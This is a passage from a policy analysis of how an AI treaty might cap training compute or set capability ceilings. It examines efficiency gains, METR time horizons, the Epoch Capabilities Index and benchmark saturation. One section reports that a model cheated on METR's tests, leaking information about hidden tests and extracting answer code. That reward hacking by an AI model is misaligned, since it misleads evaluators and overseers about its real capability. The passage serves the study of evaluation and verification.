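When Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, they could explain an efficiency gain of 3,360×. The switch to an early form of the transformer contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which also matters more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

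So part of the measured yearly gain may come from old inventions that raised efficiency more as developers moved to larger runs. The researchers illustrate this with a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new inventions. The series appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain when compared with a plainer transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as that model.

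Efficiency gains that come only from growth in training runs stop when a cap stops that growth. As a rough illustration, suppose that a measured gain of 3× a year includes a factor of 1.63 from growth alone. Under a cap, the gain would be 3/1.63, or about 1.8× a year. Training runs capped at 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about ten years, instead of 5.7, to match what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve when the cap was set.

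Economists often model capability as the quality of algorithms multiplied by training compute, so better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough compute to take advantage of them. Once the algorithms require more compute than a cap allows, further improvements do nothing until the cap is raised. The compute cap would then also be a capability ceiling, as its supporters want.

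The paper treats it as conclusively shown that past progress favoured large runs, but Epoch AI is more cautious. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Ho calls it heroic to extrapolate the results across five orders of magnitude. The study also did not test better data or post-training, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might make LSTMs look better.

Even if the result holds, it is less reassuring for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP than it sounds, because that cap is almost 80 times the run size for which the team calculated the 3,360× gain. Developers under the cap would keep the full benefit of the transformer and would miss only future inventions whose benefits require still larger runs.

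There is also some evidence of progress at a fixed amount of compute below the cap. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about the same compute as its 2020 model, GPT-3, and the newer model does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI calculates an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. Some of that gain may come from gpt-oss-20b learning from a larger model, but developers under MIRI's cap could use the same method.

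### Whether a cap would slow the research

A cap might also lead researchers to find fewer new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the history of algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. They concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from small versions.

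Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. They explain that an idea that is excellent in large runs may look ordinary or even harmful in small ones, so researchers without a large budget would discard it. Training models to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. The reverse also happens. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and then failed at large scale.

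However, Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks this is easier to explain by better data than by inventions that depend on scale. Developers can prepare better data and practice tasks without exceeding any cap on the size of a training run.

A cap on single training runs also places no limit on total research computing. A company with a large data centre could train hundreds of models just below the cap and compare them. It would have a stronger reason to do so than it has today, because efficiency would be the main way left to get ahead of competitors.

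AI systems may soon do much of this research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that work on algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which developers may automate relatively early, and that a better algorithm can be used in the very next training run. The automated researchers would run on inference compute, which a training cap doesn't limit. Ho expects a shortage of training compute to hold such research back, but he still sees about a 15 per cent chance of something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year once AI has taken over AI research. After such a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that took 10²⁹ FLOP to train at the start.

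The two sets of evidence concern different kinds of progress. A cap would probably delay the next invention as important as the transformer, because researchers could not test it at the scale where it works best. The cap would do much less to stop steady improvements in data and post-training. Nobody has measured efficiency gains among researchers who were short of compute, and Epoch AI lists this among the experiments it would like to see. Until someone does, parties can reasonably assume that *g* would be lower under a cap than it is now, but they have no basis for assuming it would be close to 1.

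### When training fits on hardware that inspectors can't see

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why lowering the cap to keep up with efficiency gains would eventually stop working. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the training run fits on fewer chips, until it fits on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. In the extreme case, someone could train such a model on a single consumer graphics card. A lower cap would make that run illegal, but reviewers would have no way of knowing about it.

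The erosion formula shows how long this might take. A capability that needs *F* operations today will need *F*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies the formula to the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored, which could complete about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. It assumes a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today and a graphics card a tenth as fast as an H100.

| Yearly gain | Fits on 16 H100s for a year after | Fits on one graphics card for a year after |
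|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.9 years | 11.5 years |
| 6× | 4.2 years | 7.1 years |
| 60× | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |

These times are too short if large runs benefit more from new methods than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only twentyfold over about a decade, less than hardware did. But distillation is most useful to people who want a small, cheap model, so an existing capable model could bring the dates forward for everyone with access to it.

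Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3× a year. Combined with a 3× efficiency gain, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in less than three and a half years. The paper concludes that monitoring must either cover a large share of the world's compute from the beginning or expand over time.

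Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller sites, but they would need to visit many more places and intrude on many more people. Barnett adds that developers might link several permitted clusters over the internet to train one model across them. He suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might prevent this, and that if it didn't, governments could ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. A competent developer might be able to disguise these transfers.

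He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments that lose track of chips can, with difficulty, find some of them again, but they cannot make researchers forget a method. He therefore thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He adds that the last chance to act may come without warning.

He assumes that models trained on such small clusters would be dangerous, which no one has shown. He also assumes that other developers would not already have much more powerful models that could help defend against them. The second assumption is reasonable if every large developer obeys the cap, because the cap would then limit the defenders but not someone training on a hidden cluster.

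### Fixed thresholds as filters

In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the models that matter. MIRI cites her on several weaknesses of its own proposal, including how little researchers know about the effect of compute used after pretraining.

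People who defend thresholds accept most of this. They want to use compute only as a first filter to select models for testing, which is how *Training Compute Thresholds* uses it. A filter can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, because if it selects a harmless model, the developer just loses some time on tests.

The defence is weaker when the filter misses a model. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, so a developer could reach it while staying well below the American thresholds. The filter would still have caught the first company to reach that capability, if it used a very large training run, but would miss those that followed. It therefore gives early warning of a new capability but is little help in tracking how far the capability has spread.

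Growth in computing, by contrast, is a reason to raise a compute threshold. Ansari notes that the European threshold is fixed while frontier training runs keep growing. He cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, since a threshold that covers too many models wastes the regulator's time. The AI Act allows such updates but contains no formula for them.

Regulators have reason to raise a trigger as ordinary runs get larger, but the parties to a cap would have to lower it as efficiency improves to keep the same models out of reach. They also can't defend the cap as only a first filter, because a run just below it faces no further test unless the agreement adds one.

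## Task-length experiments as a capability measure

A limit on capability itself doesn't loosen when algorithms improve, but states need a scale to define it. The best-known scale is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit research group, introduced in March 2025. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Task length is used as a measure of difficulty, so the model itself may finish in minutes.

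### From human times to a horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, combined two collections called HCAST and RE-Bench with 66 new short tasks. The suite now has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds at most, and a handful take 16 hours or more. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

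METR then hires professionals and times them on the same tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own checks of the task.

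To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns their results. Staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. The process takes at least a week or two.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which gives a predicted chance of success for every task length. In terms of odds, the curve is

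*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)ᵇ

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two readings determine the slope:

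*b* = ln 4 / ln (289/27) ≈ 0.58

Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

| Task length | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete a 16-hour task about one time in three, but this is an average over very different tasks. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model under a ceiling could therefore succeed every time on some tasks longer than the ceiling allows.

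### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table shows estimates from that suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
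| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The intervals around these figures are wide. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR gave a lower bound for Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

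METR has also revised its estimates. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite, and the change of tasks raised it by more than half, although METR notes that the new estimates mostly fall within the old intervals. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The first four rows of the table predate that correction.

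Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the starting year and the tasks. The right-hand column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to 160 hours (about a month of full-time work).

| Period and suite | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original paper | 7 months | 3.3× | 26 months |
| Since 2019, new suite | 196 days | 3.6× | 24 months |
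| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 6.9× | 16 months |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 10× | 13 months |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 17× | 11 months |

The last two rows cover the same period and differ because METR changed the suite. The faster rates also depend on the latest and least certain readings. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the result for Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier, and concludes that nobody can tell whether the acceleration is real or a statistical artefact.

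### Why the readings blur near the top

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model completes and harder ones it fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

Time-horizon estimates were unreliable even before models reached the longest tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discussed, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were hacking exercises and machine learning problems, which developers already train for. A model's horizon could therefore rise by several hours without the model improving as much at other kinds of work.

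Suppose states had set a ceiling of 24 hours at a 50% success rate. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is half that length, but the top of its interval is almost three times the ceiling. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. That is far wider than the uncertainty in American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests.

The human completion times add another kind of error. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the times for long tasks are more often guessed. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating each task's length as exactly known, the intervals widened by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR's averages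 also leave out people who failed a task, and counting their attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

METR expects its human times to be too long. Its contractors come to each task without background knowledge, so they probably take longer than a professional who does equivalent work every day. A two-hour task on the chart might take an experienced employee much less time.

Cheating caused the largest discrepancy. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated such runs, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest value is at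 least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

A treaty would need a rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats, and neither simple rule works well. If reviewers count cheating as failure, a model that looks for shortcuts will seem weak, even though breaking into a test takes skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. If they count it as success, they credit the model with work it never did. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two honest laboratories might get different rates.

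### Writing a ceiling in hours

In a ceiling such as "no model above eight hours at 80%", the success rate matters as much as the number of hours. On the same curve, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 27 minutes at 80% and about 52 hours at 20%. Employers need reliability, so an 80% horizon is a reasonable guide to which jobs a model could take over. An attacker who can try again after each failure may be satisfied with one success in five. A ceiling at 20% would make more sense for that danger, but the measurements would then depend on the longest and scarcest tasks.

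An 80% ceiling has a practical advantage because it draws on shorter tasks. If Opus 4.6's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's, its 80% horizon is a little over an hour, and METR has plenty of tasks of about that length with measured human times. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. On Opus 4.5's curve, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds.

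But the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR (2026) points out that its fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the curve cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes versus 32). Under a ceiling on the 80% horizon, a developer could therefore make a model more capable and also move it further below the limit.

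METR suggests a more flexible curve, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted one to 228 tasks and 26 models. He dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. He found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did.

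An 80% ceiling set at 20 minutes would fall in the flat region, where a model well below the ceiling could pass it after a small improvement. A ceiling of several hours would be safer in this respect. Fithian's difficulty scale would also be a sensible way to record a model's distance to the ceiling, since equal ratios of hours don't represent equal progress.

The parties could prevent some disputes by writing a particular task suite, its task lengths and the fitting method into the agreement. An error in the human times would then affect every country's models alike, and a later correction couldn't turn a legal model into an illegal one. But "eight hours" would then mean only a certain score on one test, and the work might not take a person eight hours. Models would also become too capable for the fixed tasks to measure, as happened with METR's.

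METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs models on them only if the provider agrees not to retain the data. A test suite for a treaty would need similar secrecy to stop developers from training on the answers. But governments would be very unlikely to accept a finding against their own company from a test they couldn't inspect, so they might need to let a few cleared experts from each country examine the tasks.

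Outsiders who run such tests today work on the developer's terms. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR was looking for signs that AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research and did not try to verify compliance with any threshold. Treaty reviewers would need longer access and the right to publish without a company's consent.

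### A horizon for each kind of work

A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a simpler version of the method to other fields. Horizons followed similar trends in most of them but differed in length. Those for operating a computer through its screen were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

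The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a separate horizon on its own cyber tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. By May 2026, AISI's cyber results were ahead of their earlier trend. That same month, METR's newest reading became only a lower bound. A state that pledged to stay under an eight-hour horizon would have to specify whose tasks it meant, and AISI's cyber tasks would be the better choice if the parties were mainly worried about hacking.

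Results from ordinary research work are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough logistic curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so the horizon would have doubled roughly every five months. That rate is close to METR's recent ones, but the October horizon is far below the 12 hours METR estimated for a model released in February. Two points per curve can't support much more than that comparison. OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that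 involved writing code to serve models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. It finds that time horizons at 80% success grew much more slowly on OpenAI's work from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its task lengths are based on how long people new to the work take, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take in a real project. These differences explain part of the gap in level, but it is harder for them to explain the slower growth, which was measured over only four months at one company.

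METR has since broadened its tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

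Research that speeds up AI development requires judgement about what to try next. A task-length horizon based on automatically marked tasks could reach the ceiling while models were still poor at choosing research directions, or it could miss a sudden improvement in that ability. Adding tasks that test judgement would make the measure reflect the danger more closely, but people would have to mark them, and reviewers from rival states might disagree on the marks.

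### The case for the unit

The time horizon still has advantages that few other capability scores share. A minister with no knowledge of benchmarks can understand that a model now completes work that takes a programmer a day. The measure has no maximum, unlike an ordinary test, where the top score is 100 per cent. It also changes gradually, so reviewers can see a model approaching a ceiling and act before it gets there, much as inspectors could watch Iran's breakout time shrink.

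The trend is more reliable than any single reading. ErnestScribbler's estimate of the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because errors that affect all models alike cancel out in comparisons over time. They would not cancel out if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which the public data couldn't rule out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an otherwise critical article, reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A growth rate could be useful in a stocktake even if reviewers couldn't tell whether a particular model was above or below an eight-hour threshold.

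The lack of an upper limit helps only if someone keeps making longer tasks, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that these are increasingly costly to build and validate. METR can't make a thousand-hour task by joining a thousand one-hour problems, because a developer could give each problem to a separate copy of the model. The later steps have to depend on the earlier ones. If a treaty body wanted 20 tasks of 160 hours each, with three people completing every task, it would have to pay for 9,600 hours of skilled work, or about five years of one person's time. At $100 an hour, that is just under $1 million, about what MIRI estimates for a single training run at its proposed cap. States could easily afford that, but if the 50% horizon doubles every four months, it would rise from 12 hours to 160 in about 15 months, and the new tasks would need to be ready before then.

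## Composite capability indices

Models soon outgrow METR's tasks, and every capability test has the same problem. A composite index is meant to avoid it by combining a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests with marked answers) into a single score. Researchers can then replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one without restarting the series.

### How quickly hard tests wear out

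The simplest capability ceiling would be a score on one very hard test, but scores on such a test can rise quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's most difficult set of mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10 per cent in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent within months, and in September OpenAI claimed 98 per cent for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

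The test was also faulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40 per cent for the original Tier 4 problems, so a perfect mathematician would have scored about 60 per cent. A state's pledge to stay under 65 per cent would have been almost impossible to break. Epoch has since published a corrected version.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The best models scored around half a per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Six months later, in September, the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. Under a ceiling of 80 per cent, Astra would have been legal with the first set-up but illegal with the second. The foundation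 treats the standard score as the fair comparison between companies, but the higher score is closer to what a well-equipped user could achieve.

A test is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI finds that tests usually take one to three years to saturate. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months".

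### How the Epoch index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from the paper by Ho and colleagues that also produced the sixfold estimate of yearly efficiency gains. It borrows a method from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score *p* is

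*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. The same equation can also be written as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best fit all the scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale.

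In an invented example, three models called Ash, Birch and Cedar take an old test and a new one.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | 5% |
| Birch | 88% | 27% |
| Cedar | Not tested | 73% |

If Ash's ability is set at 130 and Birch's at 150, Ash's score of 50 per cent on the old test puts that test's difficulty at 130, and Birch's 88 per cent gives it a slope of about 0.1. On the new test, the left-hand side of the second equation is −2.94 for Ash and −0.99 for Birch, so the slope is again about 0.1 and the difficulty about 160. Cedar's score of 73 per cent then implies an ability of about 170.

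Cedar never took the old test, but the formula predicts it would have scored 98 per cent. A model with an ability of 180 would have scored 99, so the old test could hardly have distinguished them. Testers can retire the old test without breaking the series because Ash and Birch have taken both tests. But the older models must still be available when the new test arrives, and companies eventually withdraw old models.

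The link also depends on some very low scores. If Ash had scored 3 per cent on the new test instead of 5, Cedar's ability would have come out at 166. A single difference like this matters much less with dozens of tests and hundreds of models, but the top of the scale always depends on the newest tests, which few models do well on. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how difficult those tests are.

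The slope also shows how long a benchmark can stay useful. A model must gain 2.77/*α* points of ability to go from 20 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The gain needed is about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, which would take them across ARC-AGI's useful range in 11 months and WeirdML's in two and a half years. At that rate, they would gain 70 points between two reviews five years apart, twice WeirdML's useful range.

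### The series since GPT-4

Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The table shows some of the models that set records, using Epoch's figures.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
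| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its capability index in September 2026. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. An earlier edition of the index, which had GPT-4 at 125.8, gave a recent rate of about 15 points a year. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024. From GPT-5 to Astra, the highest score rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year, so growth has stayed close to the trend.

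The index's intervals for the leading models of 2026 are about six points wide, or five months of progress at 14 points a year. METR's time-horizon interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered more than a year of progress, so the index places frontier models more precisely. Some of this precision comes from the formula assuming that one number can describe a model, and the intervals don't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

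A stocktake could also use the index to notice when progress speeds up. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations where the rate had not changed. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but not if it automatically tightens a limit.

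Equal gains on the scale may not reflect equal gains in anything people care about. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the spacing, as they do for IQ. It adds that the 2024 acceleration in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons might be a shared measurement artefact. Epoch now includes METR's results in its index, so the two measures are not independent.

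### A ceiling of 160

Suppose states had agreed early in 2026 that no model may score above 160 on Epoch's index. Epoch calls the index's absolute values "meaningless by themselves". The formula fits equally well if someone adds 1,000 to every ability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes. The parties could avoid this problem by defining the ceiling relative to named models. A score of 160 is above GPT-5's score by half the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and shifting or rescaling the index would not change that ratio.

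Re-estimation is harder to deal with because Epoch fits all the data together, so new results for some models can change the scores of others. In June, ProPakistani reported GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, exactly on the hypothetical ceiling, but Epoch's later table has it at 161.7. OpenAI would have gone from compliance to breach over the summer without changing the model. Epoch AI's *Overview* listed 41 benchmarks in June, while the later collection has 59. Scores can also go down, as when Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 in one edition to 153.1 in another.

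As with METR's task suite, the parties could fix values in the agreement, here the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, and estimate only each new model's ability. Epoch already does something similar for its indices of particular fields. Fixing these values would also preserve any mistake in the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks.

Reviewers would also have to decide how sure they need to be of a breach. By the end of July, four models had central estimates above 160, with intervals that started below it: GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All four would be illegal if a central estimate were enough, but reviewers would clear them if they had to be 95 per cent confident of a breach. The stricter standard raises the effective ceiling by only about three points, or two to three months of progress.

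A developer could also avoid getting a score. Epoch rates a model only if the model has at least four usable results. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself and takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests, it relies on figures from developers, who choose what to publish. These figures are likely biased upwards at present because developers want to look good, but under a ceiling developers would prefer to publish their worst results. Epoch partly guards against this by using a model's highest score when a benchmark has several.

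Outsiders can test only the product a company gives them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Claude Fable 5, about 8 per cent of the tasks went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 because of Anthropic's protective policies. Independent testers couldn't evaluate the related Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly, so a stocktake that relied on public scores would have missed it.

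Parties would have to use the same tests as well as the same formula. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and according to an online note titled *Epoch AI*, the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Parties could end up negotiating over which tests to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, so a delegation whose companies were weak at mathematics might have reason to propose more mathematics tests.

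### When the publisher changes the test

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as an average of a small set of tests, using weights it has chosen. Replacing an easy test with a hard one therefore lowers every model's score. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the index brought the top scores down from 73 to 50 or below because the company wanted to leave room for later improvement. The Epoch index estimates each test's difficulty and adjusts for it.

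Four more updates followed between June and September 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 16 June | More weight on tasks that models carry out as agents; three tests upgraded, one removed |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New AI models to grade answers; one test updated |
| 4.2 | 4 September | Saturated science test removed, two tests added, more weight on private questions |
| 4.3 | 7 September | One test made harder, one added |

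Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, on version 4.3, it scored 51, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. A treaty ceiling of 60 "on the Artificial Analysis index" would have prohibited Opus 5 in August, then permitted it in September along with two models that scored higher.

Astra scored 61 on an earlier version of the index. Version 4.1.1 was still current when OpenAI released the model on 3 September. If the 61 came from that version, Astra went from two points behind Opus 5 to two points ahead, although neither model had changed. In that case, Astra lost 8 points and Opus 5 lost 12, so reviewers could not convert old scores to new ones by subtracting a fixed number.

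The company has good commercial reasons for these updates. Its customers want to know which model is best for current work, and Artificial Analysis (2026) says that private questions make the index harder to game. Parties that wrote one version into a treaty would also have to preserve the AI models that grade the answers, because the August upgrade to the graders slightly raised scores.

Manifold's forecasting market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses whatever scores Epoch reports at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores has changed by then, whoever settles the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. An ambiguous result is a bigger problem for governments that must decide whether a model is legal than it is for bettors.

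### Whether a general score tracks danger

A general score is informative about specific abilities. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' formula accounts, on average, for about 81 per cent of the variation in scores. A ceiling on general capability would therefore probably limit hacking ability to some extent.

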